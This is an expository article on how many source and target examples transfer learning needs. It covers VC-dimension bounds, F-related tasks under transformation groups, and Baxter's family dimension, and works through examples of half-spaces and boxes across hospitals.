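# How many source and target examples transfer needs: what VC-dimension bounds promise and what they leave out

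## Sample size for a single task: error, hypothesis class and VC dimension

Transfer learning uses labelled examples from one problem to help a computer learn another, usually because labels for the second are scarce. A hospital may have a few hundred scans with a confirmed diagnosis, while other hospitals, with somewhat different machines and patients, have many thousands. The problem on which a small error matters is the target task, and the problems that only supply examples are source tasks. People mostly find out whether source examples help by trying them, but part of the question has a mathematical answer. Statistical learning theory, which grew out of work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the early 1970s and by Leslie Valiant in 1984, gives numbers of examples that are enough for a small error whatever the data look like. Its numbers for a single task without source examples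 are the baseline that transfer has to improve on.

### A task and its errors

A task is a probability distribution over labelled examples, each one a pair of an input x and a label y that is 0 or 1. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, use medical images as an illustration: x is a scan, and y is 1 if the scan shows a certain abnormality. A classifier h is any rule that turns an input into a label. Its true error is the probability that it gets a fresh example wrong:

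er(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y]

A learner cannot compute the true error of h because it does not know the distribution. It has only m examples drawn independently from that distribution, and can compute the training error êr(h), the fraction of those examples that h gets wrong.

A learner chooses from a hypothesis class H, a set of classifiers fixed before the data arrive. One example is the class of half-spaces in R^p. Each input x is a list of p numbers, such as one patient's laboratory readings. A half-space classifier has a weight for each number and a threshold θ, and it outputs 1 exactly when the weighted sum w·x is at least θ. It divides the input space in two with a flat boundary. With p = 1000, the learner must find 1000 weights and one threshold.

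The excess error of a classifier is its true error minus the true error of the best classifier in H. Sample-size theorems bound this quantity, so their guarantees are relative to H. If the best half-space gets 30% of patients wrong, an excess error of at most 0.1 still allows up to 40% wrong. In the realizable case, some classifier in H has true error zero, so excess error equals true error. The agnostic case drops this assumption. There may be no half-space that fits all the labels, and identical inputs may even have different labels, so the aim is only to come close to the error of the best classifier in H.

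An unlucky random sample can mislead any learner, so the guarantees have two parameters, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, the excess error is at most ε. This is why Valiant's framework is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning.

### Counting labellings instead of classifiers

For a finite class, a sufficient sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of classifiers. There are infinitely many half-spaces, so this bound gives no finite sample size for them. Instead, we can count how many different labellings the class can produce on a finite set of points.

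H shatters a set of k points if, for each of the 2^k ways to label them, some classifier in H produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension of H, written VC(H) and named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that H shatters.

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives two examples on a line. Let H contain all threshold rules "label 1 if x < a, otherwise 0". One point can get either label, depending on a, but two points cannot get every labelling, because a rule that gives 0 to the left point must also give 0 to the right one. The VC dimension is therefore 1. If H instead contains all intervals, with label 1 inside and 0 outside, two points can get all four labellings but three points can never get 1, 0, 1, so the VC dimension is 2. One shattered set of size d is enough to prove that the dimension is at least d, but proving that it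 is at most d requires showing that no set of size d + 1 can be shattered.

The VC dimension of half-spaces in R^p is p + 1. *Neural Network Learning* (Anthony and Bartlett, 2009) proves this with a short linear algebra argument. Write each point as a row of p + 1 numbers, its p coordinates followed by −1. If p + 1 such rows are linearly independent, the equations w·xᵢ − θ = vᵢ have a solution for any values vᵢ, so half-spaces can produce every labelling of the points. With p + 2 points the rows must be dependent, so one of them is a linear combination of the others with coefficients aᵢ. Label each of the other points 1 if its coefficient is positive and 0 if it is negative. Any half-space that produces those labels gives the remaining point a value of at least zero, so it cannot label that point 0.

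For p = 1000, the VC dimension is therefore 1001, the same as the number of adjustable parameters. The two are often equal, but not always. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class built from sine waves that has one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

### Why a shattered set teaches nothing

Suppose H shatters a set of 2m points, the task draws its inputs uniformly from that set, and a learner sees m labelled examples. At least half of the points remain unseen. For every possible labelling of the unseen points, some classifier in H produces it and also fits the examples. The examples therefore rule out none of these labellings, and the learner's guesses on the unseen points are no better than coin flips.

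This sets a lower limit on the number of examples needed. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that if H shatters some set of size 2m, then for any learning algorithm there is a task on which some classifier in H is perfect but, with probability at least 1/7, the algorithm's error after m examples is at least 1/8. Half-spaces with p = 1000 shatter a set of 1000 points, so 500 examples are not enough to guarantee ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 on every task. The theorem proves only that such a hard task exists, and a hospital's patients may be much easier to classify.

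Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani, in their textbook chapter *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, show that the number of examples needed grows like d/ε, where ε is the allowed error. They take d points that the class shatters, put probability 1 − 8ε on one of them, and spread the remaining 8ε evenly over the other d − 1. A learner must still see about half of those others to do well. With d = 1001 and ε = 0.01, only 8% of draws come from those 1,000 points, so seeing 500 different ones takes more than 6,000 examples on average.

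### Sauer's lemma and uniform convergence

Above the VC dimension things improve quickly. Let Π(m) be the largest number of different labellings that H produces on any m points. While m is at most d = VC(H), Π(m) is 2^m. Beyond that, Sauer's lemma gives

Π(m) ≤ C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d) ≤ (em/d)^d,

where C(m,i) is the number of ways to pick i points out of m. In words: once there are more points than the VC dimension, the number of labellings grows only like a polynomial in m, of degree d, while the number of conceivable labellings goes on doubling with each point. Threshold rules on a line reach the first bound exactly: on ten points they produce 11 labellings out of 1,024. Half-spaces with p = 1000 produce at most about 2^4768 labellings on 10,000 points, which is an enormous number and still a vanishing fraction of 2^10000.

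Why does this help? For one classifier fixed in advance, training error is a good estimate of true error after very few examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean, 185 examples are enough to put the two within 0.1 of each other with probability 0.95. But a learner picks its classifier after looking at the data, and among infinitely many candidates some may look good by luck. What the learner needs is uniform convergence: training error and true error close for every classifier in H at once. Anthony and Bartlett prove it in the form

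P[some h in H has |er(h) − êr(h)| > γ] ≤ 4·Π(2m)·exp(−γ²m/8).

The proof goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, and its main step explains why 2m appears in the bound. It introduces a second sample of the same size and uses the error on it as a stand-in for the true error. If some classifier's training error is far from its true error, then with probability at least one half its errors on the two samples are also far apart. All 2m examples come from the same distribution, so randomly swapping pairs between the samples doesn't change the probabilities. Once the 2m points are fixed, the classifiers in H can label them in at most Π(2m) different ways, however many classifiers H contains. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a large gap for each labeling, and adding these bounds gives at most Π(2m) times a factor that shrinks exponentially in m. The total goes to zero as m grows because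 Π(2m) grows only polynomially, whereas if it grew like 2^(2m), the bound would never drop below 1.

### The sample-size formula

Let the learner pick the classifier ĥ with the lowest training error, and let h* be the best classifier in H. If every gap between training and true error is at most γ, then

er(ĥ) ≤ êr(ĥ) + γ ≤ êr(h*) + γ ≤ er(h*) + 2γ.

The excess error is at most 2γ, so a goal of ε calls for γ = ε/2. Put that into the uniform convergence bound, replace Π(2m) by Sauer's polynomial, and ask for a failure probability of at most δ. The result is

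m ≥ (32/ε²)·[VC(H)·ln(2em/VC(H)) + ln(4/δ)],

which has m on both sides. Anthony and Bartlett clear it from the right with an elementary inequality for logarithms and arrive at a formula one can use directly:

m ≥ (64/ε²)·[2·VC(H)·ln(12/ε) + ln(4/δ)].

The logarithms are natural, both in the textbook's notation and in the inequality used in the last step. Reading them as base 2 would inflate every sample size by 44%.

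The sample size grows with 1/ε² and, more slowly, with ln(12/ε), so halving ε multiplies it by a little more than four. The logarithm comes from the polynomial in Sauer's lemma. VC(H) enters linearly, so a class with a tenth of the dimension needs about a tenth of the examples. When the VC dimension is large, raising the confidence takes relatively few extra examples, because δ appears only in the term ln(4/δ). The formula has large constants and no term for the distribution of the data, so it holds even for the worst task.

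For half-spaces with p = 1000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first term in the bracket is 2 × 1001 × ln 120 ≈ 9,584.6 and the second is ln 80 ≈ 4.4. Multiplying their sum by 6,400 gives about 61.4 million examples. Lowering δ to one in a million would add only about 69,000.

Those 61 million examples guarantee an excess error of at most 0.1, while a guarantee of 0.2 takes about 13.1 million. If we use the formula only to conclude that every training error lies within 0.1 of the true error, the chain of inequalities above gives a bound of 0.2 on the excess error, even with all 61 million examples. A good part of the 61 million also comes from simplifying the formula. Solving the version with m on both sides numerically gives about 39 million.

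### How much of this is necessary

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give upper and lower bounds on the sample size for agnostic learning, both of order (VC(H) + ln(1/δ))/ε². So the factor ln(12/ε) can be removed, but the linear dependence on VC(H) and the factor 1/ε² cannot. Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, notes that minimizing training error reaches this order for ordinary classes, and extends the same order to classes whose classifiers leave some inputs unlabeled.

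In the realizable case, the number of examples needed is on the order of (VC(H) + ln(1/δ))/ε, so it grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². A classifier with an error rate above ε has probability at most (1 − ε)^m of making no mistakes on m examples, and the learner can discard it after one mistake. In the agnostic case, even the best classifier makes mistakes, so the learner has to distinguish an error rate of 0.30 from one of 0.31, for example. The random variation in an average shrinks like 1/√m, so distinguishing two rates that differ by ε takes on the order of 1/ε² examples. Ben-David and colleagues report that the 1/ε² can remain even when every input has one fixed, correct label, as long as the rule behind the labels may lie outside H. This holds for any class containing two classifiers that disagree on infinitely many points, such as the class of half-spaces.

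Kearns and Vazirani show that the probability that some classifier with no training mistakes has true error above ε is at most 2·(2em/d)^d·2^(−εm/2), where m is the number of examples and d is the VC dimension. Setting this bound to 0.05 with d = 1001 and ε = 0.1 gives about 202,000 examples, nearly two hundred times fewer than the 39 million. But using the smaller figure requires reason to believe that a perfect half-space exists, which seems optimistic for patients and diagnoses.

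Most tasks presumably fall somewhere between. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, settled how the rate changes on the way. If L* is the error of the best classifier in H, the lowest excess error that m examples can guarantee is of order

√(L*·(VC(H) + ln(1/δ))/m) + (VC(H) + ln(1/δ))/m.

When L* = 0, the square-root term vanishes and the bound gives the realizable rate. When L* is a sizeable constant, the square-root term dominates and the bound gives the agnostic rate. The bound depends on VC(H) for every value of L*, because VC(H) appears in both terms.

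### What other tasks might contribute

No hospital can collect a thousand readings from each of 61 million patients, and even 202,000 patients would be difficult for most. Checking one fixed classifier took only 185 examples, so nearly all of the sample requirement comes from the size of the class that the learner has to search. This suggests doing as much of the search as possible with examples from other tasks. Suppose that other hospitals take the same thousand readings for the same disease, but each hospital's instruments add their own unknown constant to every reading. The tasks then differ by a shift of the inputs, and the same weights suit every hospital. *A Notion of Task Relatedness Yielding Provable Multiple-Task Learning Guarantees* (Ben-David and Borbely, 2008) gives precise conditions under which related tasks reduce the sufficient sample below what single-task learning requires.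 Can examples from other tasks replace most of the 61 million, and if so, how many source and target examples are enough?

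## Related tasks: transformations and equivalence classes of hypotheses

*A Theoretical Framework for Learning from a Pool of Disparate Data Sources* (Ben-David, Gehrke and Schuller, 2002), the first version of this theory, considers a diagnostic tool that has to learn from the records of many hospitals, each of which stores the same kind of record in its own format. People usually write translations between the formats by hand. The paper's learner instead assumes that some translation from a known family connects any two hospitals. Without identifying which one, it looks for a classifier that is correct up to a translation from that family.

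Ben-David and Schuller (2003), in *Exploiting Task Relatedness for Multiple Task Learning*, turned the idea into a theory of related tasks. The journal version is the 2008 paper by Ben-David and Borbely (Schuller's later name). Earlier theories of learning several tasks together counted tasks as related if a particular algorithm gave similar results on them. The 2003 definition refers only to the distributions that the examples come from, so whether two hospitals' tasks are related doesn't depend on the algorithm used. *Learning Multiple Tasks with Kernel Methods* explains that Jonathan Baxter's bounds of 2000 limited the average error over all the tasks, while the 2003 bounds are tighter and limit the error on each one. A bound on the average over fifty hospitals is not much use to the one hospital that has few labelled scans, since its own error could be the worst of the fifty.

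### Transformations and F-related tasks

A transformation f maps each input to another input, and F is a set of transformations that we fix before the data arrive. Two tasks are F-related if some f in F turns one into the other, meaning that if we draw an example (x, y) from the first task, replace x by f(x) and keep y the same, the result has the distribution of the second task. For the hospitals with different instruments, F is the set of all shifts f(x) = x + c, where c is a list of p numbers that the learner does not know for any hospital.

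The patient's diagnosis stays the same and only the recorded numbers change. A classifier that is good at the first hospital will therefore often be bad at the second, but a transformation of the input can correct this. The classifier h∘f applies f to the input and then h to the result. Two classifiers are equivalent, written h ~ h', if h' = h∘f for some f in F. The equivalence class [h] is the set of all classifiers h∘f with f in F.

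The theory puts two conditions on F and H. The first is that H must be closed under F, meaning that if h is in H and f is in F, then h∘f is also in H. Half-spaces whose threshold is fixed at zero are not closed under shifts. If the best boundary at one hospital passes through the origin, the corresponding boundary at the next hospital usually doesn't, so the learner can't choose it unless the threshold is free.

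The second condition is that F must be a group. It has to contain the transformation that changes nothing, the combination of any two of its members, and the inverse of each member, which undoes it. Without inverses, ~ may not sort the classifiers into separate classes. For example, with threshold rules on a line, "label 1 if x ≥ a", suppose F contains only the upward shifts f(x) = x + c with c ≥ 0. Applying such a shift before the rule lowers its threshold from a to a − c, so we can reach the rule with threshold 3 from the rule with threshold 5, but not the reverse. Learning the second task can also fail. Suppose the first task labels an input 1 exactly when x ≥ 5, and the second task is the same with 2 added to every input, so the correct threshold is 7. The rule with threshold 5 is perfect on the first task, but every rule we can reach from it has a threshold of 5 or lower and so mislabels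 the inputs between 5 and 7 on the second.

This condition rules out some of the record formats that motivated the work. If a hospital stores ages in ten-year bands, the transformation can't be undone, because 41 and 48 become the same entry. Rounding, merging categories and omitting a reading also have no inverse, whereas changes of offset or unit do.

### The best error in a class is the same on every related task

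The definitions are useful because a lemma guarantees that if two tasks are F-related, the lowest error that any member of [h] achieves is the same on both tasks.

To prove it, let f be the transformation that turns task 1 into task 2. An example from task 2 is then an example (x, y) from task 1 with f(x) in place of x. For any classifier g this gives

er₂(g) = P₁[g(f(x)) ≠ y] = er₁(g∘f),

where the subscripts say which task the probability refers to. If g belongs to [h], then g = h∘f' for some f' in F, and g∘f = h∘f'∘f belongs to [h] too, because F contains the combination of f and f'. So for every member of the class there is another member whose error on task 1 equals the first one's error on task 2. The best error on task 1 is therefore no higher than the best error on task 2. The same argument with the inverse of f gives er₁(g) = er₂(g∘f⁻¹), and so the best error on task 2 is no higher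 than the best error on task 1. The two are equal.

An individual classifier in [h] may have completely different errors on the two tasks, but the lowest error achievable within [h] is the same on both. We can therefore use the source hospitals to evaluate a class for the target hospital. If a class contains, for each source hospital, a classifier with 5% error there, it also contains one with 5% error at the target hospital, probably a different one. Target examples are then needed only to choose a classifier from the class.

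How hard that is depends on the size of the class, measured by the class dimension d_max, which is the largest VC dimension of any single equivalence class. The source examples are used to find the right class, and a different quantity, the family dimension d_fam(n), determines how many of them are enough.

### Half-spaces under shifts

A half-space outputs 1 when w·x ≥ θ. If we shift the input by c first, it outputs 1 when w·x + w·c ≥ θ, which is the same as w·x ≥ θ − w·c. The weights have not changed and the threshold has moved by w·c. Since c may be anything, the threshold can move to any value at all. Each equivalence class therefore consists of all half-spaces with one direction, that is, with the same weights up to a positive factor. (The constant classifiers, which have all weights zero, each form a class of their own.)

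Suppose each patient has only two readings, x₁ and x₂, and the correct rule at the first hospital is 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 10. The second hospital's instruments read 3 higher on the first test and 1 lower on the second. This raises every patient's weighted sum by 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, so the correct rule there is 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 15. The learner at the second hospital only needs to find the threshold of 15, not the separate shifts of 3 and −1.

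All members of such a class rank patients in the same order, by w·x, and differ only in their threshold. They are threshold rules on a line, so each class has VC dimension 1. Therefore d_max = 1, compared with 1001 for all half-spaces when p = 1000.

This case is very favourable, because the thousand unknown offsets at each hospital collapse into one unknown number. *A Foliated View of Transfer Learning* (Petangoda, Monk and Deisenroth, 2020) adopts the 2003 definition and describes it geometrically: the classes are like parallel lines that fill the space of all classifiers, and a learner that knows the right line only has to search along it. The paper says that each line, or higher-dimensional sheet, has the same dimension as the set of transformations. In the half-space example, that dimension is only an upper limit. The shifts have a thousand dimensions, but 999 of them move the inputs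 parallel to the boundary and leave the half-space unchanged, so each class has only one. Counting the parameters of F can therefore greatly overstate how much has to be learned from the target examples.

### Boxes under shifts

The 2002 paper worked out another example in detail. Let H be the class of axis-aligned boxes in R^p, where a classifier outputs 1 if every reading lies inside its own interval, which we can think of as its normal range. A shift moves a box without changing its side lengths, so each equivalence class contains all boxes with the same side lengths. Hospitals with different offsets then have normal ranges of the same width that start at different values.

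The algorithm assumes no noise, so that in each task some box labels every input correctly. In each source data set, it takes the examples with label 1 and measures, for each reading, the distance between the smallest and largest values. For each reading, it then keeps the longest distance found in any data set. The examples labelled 1 all lie inside the true box, so these distances never exceed the true side lengths, and the longest is the closest to the truth. The target examples are needed only to position a box with these sides.

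The bound on its failure probability takes a few steps. Along each axis, mark off a thin strip at each end of the true box, just wide enough that an example falls in it with probability ε/2p. If some data set has an example in both strips, the side that the algorithm keeps for this axis is at most the two strips too short. If that happens for every axis, a box with the learned sides fits inside the true box and misses only parts of the 2p strips, so the class contains a classifier with error at most ε. A data set of m examples misses a given strip with probability (1 − ε/2p)^m, and so misses at least one of the two with probability at most 2(1 − ε/2p)^m. The algorithm fails on this axis only if all n data sets do, and there are p axes. The failure probability is therefore at most

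p·(2(1 − ε/2p)^m)^n.

With p = 2, ε = 0.1 and m = 100, each strip has probability 0.025, a data set misses a given strip with probability about 0.08, and the failure probability with one source task is at most 0.32. With ten source tasks, the bound is about 2 in 100 million. Getting the bound down to 0.05 takes 174 examples from a single source or 42 from each of ten. Using ten sources takes more examples in total but far fewer per hospital, and examples per hospital are usually scarcer.

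With fewer than 28 examples per source, 2 × 0.975^m is above 1, and raising it to the power n makes it larger, so the bound gives no guarantee however many sources there are. This is a weakness of the formula more than of the algorithm, because the factor 2 double-counts data sets that miss both strips. The exact probability of missing at least one strip is 2 × 0.975^m − 0.95^m, which is about 0.85 for m = 20. With fifty sources, this gives a failure probability below 0.0005. Many small data sets can therefore be enough, at least in a problem this simple.

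This algorithm is sensitive to label errors. One healthy-looking patient far outside the normal range, labeled 1 by mistake, permanently stretches a side. More sources make such a mistake more likely, so extra data can make the algorithm worse. The later theory compares whole classes by their training errors and so tolerates noisy labels.

A box has 2p free numbers, p for its sides and p for its position. Shifts leave only the position to be learned for the target, which halves the free numbers but reduces the VC dimension by less than half. The VC dimension of all boxes is 2p. *Convolutions of sets with bounded VC-dimension are uniformly continuous* (2018) briefly explains why it is no higher. At most 2p points, the extreme ones on each axis, determine the smallest box around a set, so any box that contains those points contains the whole set.

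Rescaling the axes turns a single box into a cube without changing the labellings its shifted copies can produce. Despres (2014), in *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of cubes in R^d*, showed that cubes of any size can shatter at most (3p + 1)/2 points, rounded down, so shifted copies of one cube cannot shatter more. His argument starts from the same list of extreme points, with two places for each axis. Every point of a shattered set must be on the list. Suppose two axes each have two extreme points that appear nowhere else on the list. Some cube leaves out exactly the two on the first axis and keeps the two on the second, so the points spread further along the first axis than along the second. Another cube does the reverse, which implies the opposite, a contradiction. So on all axes but one, at least one extreme point must fill a second place, and counting places gives the limit.

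*VC-dimension of generalized progressions in some nonabelian groups* (2025) reports a flaw in the other half of his paper, the proof that some set of this size can be shattered. *On the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of products of intervals in R^d* (2021) proved that the value is nevertheless right for cubes of all sizes. When p is even, translated copies of one cube are enough to reach it. In the plane, a square of side 10 can be moved to pick out any subset of the three points (1, −1), (2, 0) and (−1, 1), always with the origin inside it. In more dimensions we can therefore group the axes into pairs, put three such points in each pair with zeros for the other coordinates, and treat the pairs separately.

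So d_max is 3 in the plane, compared with 4 for all boxes, and 1500 for p = 1000, compared with 2000. On a line it is 2, the same as for intervals of every length, so the source tasks bring no reduction. The unknown shifts are the same for half-spaces and boxes, but the dimension falls by a factor of a thousand for half-spaces and by a quarter for boxes. The saving depends on F and H together, and there seems to be no way to determine it from F alone.

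### Choosing the transformations

The definition allows any group F, however small or large. If F contains only the identity transformation, F-related tasks have identical distributions, each equivalence class has a single member, and d_max = 0. Every source example is then also an example of the target task, so the learner can pool the source and target examples, and the problem reduces to learning a single task.

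At the other extreme, suppose that hospitals may differ by any shift and rotation of the input space. A rotation can turn any direction into any other, so all non-constant half-spaces fall into one class. The tasks are still F-related, but d_max is now 1001, and the source tasks give the learner no information about which classifier to use.

An F that looks harmless can lead to nearly the same result. Suppose that each hospital also uses its own unit for each reading, so that the transformations are f(x) = s·x + c with an unknown positive factor s for every reading. The weights of the half-space then change from hospital to hospital, and only their signs stay the same. Consider the class in which all weights are positive, and the p points that have a 1 in one coordinate and 0 elsewhere. Set the threshold to 1, and give a reading the weight 2 if its point should get the label 1 and the weight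 ½ if not. This produces every labelling of these points, so d_max is at least 1000, compared with 1 when only the offsets are unknown and 1001 for the whole of H. Someone should therefore find out the units, since this takes one phone call per hospital and preserves nearly the whole benefit of transfer.

The choice of F is therefore a guess, made in advance, about how the tasks are related. A smaller F gives a stronger guarantee, but the tasks are less likely to meet the theorem's conditions.

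### What F-relatedness is not

The best-known kind of difference between source and target is covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes but the labelling rule stays the same. For example, one hospital may see older patients than another, while a given list of readings has the same probability of disease at both. Between F-related tasks, the labelling rule usually changes. In the example with two readings, the hospitals use different instruments, so a patient whose weighted sum is 12 gets the label 1 at the first hospital, where the threshold is 10, and 0 at the second, where it is 15.

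If the labelling rule is the same everywhere and some classifier in H expresses it, that classifier is right at every hospital. Pooling the examples then makes sense, though the source may have few examples of the kind of patient the target sees. Under F-relatedness, there may be no classifier that is good at both hospitals. A half-space trained on the pooled examples would put its threshold around 10 to 15 and misdiagnose patients in at least one hospital, and more data would not help.

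F-relatedness is stricter than covariate shift in another respect. Under shifts, it requires the whole distribution of readings to move by a single vector c, so a hospital that uses different instruments and also sees sicker patients is not F-related to the first. Both descriptions can apply at once, for instance when the shift is parallel to the boundary, so that w·c = 0 and the threshold does not change.

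*A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (Shao, Montasser and Blum, 2022) also uses groups of transformations, but it studies single tasks in which transforming an input leaves its label unchanged, as when a rotated picture of a car is still a picture of a car. The group sorts the inputs into orbits, each containing everything that one input can turn into, and the correct label is constant on each orbit. If the transformations were shifts of patients' readings, there would be only one orbit, because any list of readings can be shifted into any other, and all patients would have to get the same diagnosis. F-relatedness has no such consequence because it applies one shift to a whole hospital at a time. In the invariance setting, a larger group merges orbits, which leaves fewer labels to learn and can reduce an infinite VC dimension to 1, whereas under F-relatedness it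 makes the equivalence classes larger and leaves more for the target examples to decide.

Related tasks need not be similar. Petangoda and colleagues call two tasks related if a permitted transformation connects them, and similar if the distance between them is small. If the permitted transformations are shifts, two hospitals whose instruments differ by a very large offset are related, even though a classifier from one would be useless at the other until somebody adjusted the threshold. Hospitals whose best directions differ by one degree are similar but not related under shifts. Petangoda and colleagues connect similarity with the common practice of training a model on a large data set and then updating it on the new task, which relies on the first solution being a good initial guess. *Task-group Relatedness and Generalization Bounds for Regularized Multi-task Learning* (2014) mentions,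 alongside F-relatedness, another line of work in which tasks share a low-dimensional representation of the inputs instead of a group of transformations.

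## The dimension that sets the source sample size

For half-spaces under shifts, identifying the right equivalence class from the source examples means finding the thousand weights. Each source hospital also has its own threshold. These thresholds are useless to the target hospital, but the learner can't ignore them, because the same weights can have a low or high error at a hospital depending on the threshold. To compare two sets of weights, the learner has to give each set its best threshold at every source hospital and then compare the errors. The number of examples this takes depends on how freely one class can fit several hospitals at once, using a different threshold at each.

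### Shattering a table

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, extended shattering from a list of points to a table. His learner starts with a family of hypothesis classes and must pick one that suits many tasks. The equivalence classes of the previous section are one such family.

The table has m inputs in each of n rows, one row per task. To label it, we choose one class from the family, then choose a classifier from that class for each row and apply it to the inputs in that row. The family shatters the table if it can produce all 2^(nm) labellings in this way. Different labellings may use different classes. The family dimension d_fam(n) is the largest m for which the family shatters some n-by-m table.

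Suppose each patient has a single reading (p = 1). Apart from the constant classifiers, there are two classes, the rules "1 if x ≥ θ" and the rules "1 if x ≤ θ". With one hospital, two patients can get all four labellings because we may use whichever class fits, so d_fam(1) = 2. Now suppose there are two hospitals with two patients each, and the label 1 goes only to the patient with the higher reading at the first hospital and only to the patient with the lower reading at the second. The first hospital's labels require the first class and the second hospital's require the second. No single class can produce both, so d_fam(2) = 1.

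A few facts hold for any F and H. With a single row, choosing a class and then a classifier from it amounts to choosing any classifier in H, so d_fam(1) = VC(H). Deleting a row from a shattered table leaves a shattered table, so d_fam(n) never rises as n grows. It also never falls below d_max. To see this, take d_max points that one class shatters and copy them into every row. That class can label each row in every way, whatever it does in the others. Therefore

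d_max ≤ d_fam(n) ≤ VC(H).

Where d_fam(n) lies between these limits depends on the transformations in F. If F contains only the identity, every row must use the same classifier, and d_fam(n) is VC(H)/n rounded down. If F contains all shifts and rotations, the non-constant half-spaces form a single class, and d_fam(n) stays at 1001 however many hospitals contribute. For boxes under shifts with p = 1000, d_fam(n) is between 1500 and 2000, so even a million source tasks can't reduce it by more than a quarter.

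### Baxter's theorem

Suppose the learner has m_S examples from each of n source tasks. Baxter proves that if

m_S ≥ (88/ε²)·[2·d_fam(n)·ln(22/ε) + (1/n)·ln(4/δ)],

then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds for every class in the family and every choice of n classifiers from it, one per task: their true error, averaged over the n tasks, is less than their average training error plus ε. This is uniform convergence for whole tables. A learner that picks the class and the n classifiers with the lowest average training error therefore has an average excess error of at most about ε. The best possible choice does not depend on the sample, so by Hoeffding's inequality its training error is very close to its true error and adds almost nothing.

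The proof follows the one for a single task. If we string the rows together into one list of nm points, the n classifiers act like one classifier on that list. We can call the set of all such combinations the joint class. The examples no longer come from one distribution, but each example and its partner in the second sample come from the same hospital, so swapping them still changes no probabilities. The probability of a large gap is then at most

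4·Π(n, 2m)·exp(−ε²nm/64),

where Π(n, 2m) is the largest number of labellings the family produces on a table with n rows and 2m columns. The exponent contains nm, so every example from every hospital counts. Baxter bounds Π(n, 2m) by (2em/d_fam(n))^(n·d_fam(n)), using Sauer's lemma. Taking logarithms and dividing by n gives the number of examples per task, which is why n remains only in the small term with δ and inside d_fam(n).

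### Half-spaces that share their weights

We can calculate d_fam(n) for the hospitals with unknown offsets. Suppose hospital i has threshold θᵢ, so that a patient x there gets the label 1 when w·x − θᵢ ≥ 0. We append n numbers to the patient's p readings, with a 1 in the i-th new position and 0 in the others, and we append −θ₁, …, −θₙ to the weights. The weighted sum of the extended list is then w·x − θᵢ, so the n classifiers become one half-space in p + n dimensions whose boundary passes through the origin.

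Half-spaces through the origin have a VC dimension equal to the number of dimensions, one less than half-spaces with a free threshold. Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2023), in *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task*, state both values. The difference matters here, because the n thresholds are already among the p + n weights, and a further one would count something twice. If the family shatters a table with nm cells, then nm ≤ p + n, and so

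d_fam(n) ≤ 1 + p/n.

Up to rounding, this is also the exact value. Suppose every row has one patient whose readings are all zero, and each further patient has a 1 in a single reading that is zero for everyone else. There are enough readings for p further patients. The extended lists are then linearly independent, so half-spaces can give them any labels.

With p = 1000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Baxter's formula gives these numbers:

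| Source tasks n | 1 + p/n | Examples per source task | Source examples in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1001 | 95.1 million | 95.1 million |
| 10 | 101 | 9.6 million | 95.9 million |
| 100 | 11 | 1.04 million | 104 million |
| 1000 | 2 | 190,000 | 190 million |

The formula for a single task gave 61.4 million examples, so the first row shows that Baxter's constants are somewhat looser. Each unit of dimension requires about 95,000 examples, so the total is about 95,000 × (p + n). The weights account for a thousand units, which all hospitals share, and each hospital adds one unit for its own threshold. Adding hospitals therefore raises the total number of examples but lowers the number per hospital, toward a floor of about 95,000.

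Baxter's proof contains a slip that affects larger n. It treats the VC dimension of the joint class as equal to n·d_fam(n), which overlooks sets with more points in some rows than in others. With 2,000 hospitals, d_fam(n) is 1 and the product is 2,000, but the joint class shatters 3,000 patients, two at each of 1,000 hospitals and one at each of the rest. Replacing d_fam(n) in the formula with the VC dimension of the joint class divided by n fixes this. For half-spaces, the new value is 1 + p/n without rounding, so the table doesn't change. In general, the new value is less than three times d_fam(n) as long as d_fam(n) is at least 1, because we can cut a long row into several shorter ones that use the same classifier.

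Baxter also proves that any algorithm that has to do well on average on every possible set of n tasks needs at least on the order of d_fam(n)/ε² examples per task. Aliakbarpour and colleagues give matching orders for the total number of examples, using the VC dimension of the joint class directly, which avoids the slip. The dimension therefore sets the sample size up to constants and a logarithm, but the constants are large. At ε = 0.01, the parts of Baxter's upper and lower bounds that contain d_fam(n) differ by a factor of about 830,000.

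### Two patients per hospital

Baxter's theorem bounds the errors of all n source classifiers, including their thresholds, but transfer doesn't need those thresholds. Aliakbarpour and colleagues asked how few examples per task are enough to learn only the shared part. They found that two are enough when the tasks share a direction but each has its own threshold, as the hospitals do.

Suppose some weights give a healthy patient a higher score than a sick patient from the same hospital. No threshold labels both correctly, so those weights are wrong if a perfect classifier exists. A single patient never rules out any weights, because some threshold always fits. The learner therefore takes two patients from each hospital and picks the weights that put the fewest pairs in the wrong order. If the best threshold for some weights still misdiagnoses a fraction e of a hospital's patients, the probability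 that a random pair from that hospital is in the wrong order is at least a constant times e². With enough hospitals, the learner can detect poor weights, even though two patients are far too few to set any one hospital's threshold.

This takes on the order of p·ln(1/ε)/ε² source tasks. With p = 1000 and ε = 0.1, that is 230,000 times an unspecified constant, which is more hospitals than any country has, though a phone company has that many users. The result also assumes that every task has a perfect classifier. With noisy labels, even the correct weights put some pairs in the wrong order, and the paper's method for that case needs on the order of 1/ε² examples per task, up to a logarithmic factor. The number of examples per hospital can't come down to two without assuming perfect labels, although Baxter's 95,000 seems very wasteful for placing one threshold.

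### Finite sets of transformations or classes

The trick with extended lists works only for half-spaces. The 2002 paper by Ben-David, Gehrke and Schuller bounds d_fam(n) in two more general cases. Both proofs count how many label tables the family can produce and use the fact that shattering a table requires 2^(nm) of them, so the logarithms here are base 2.

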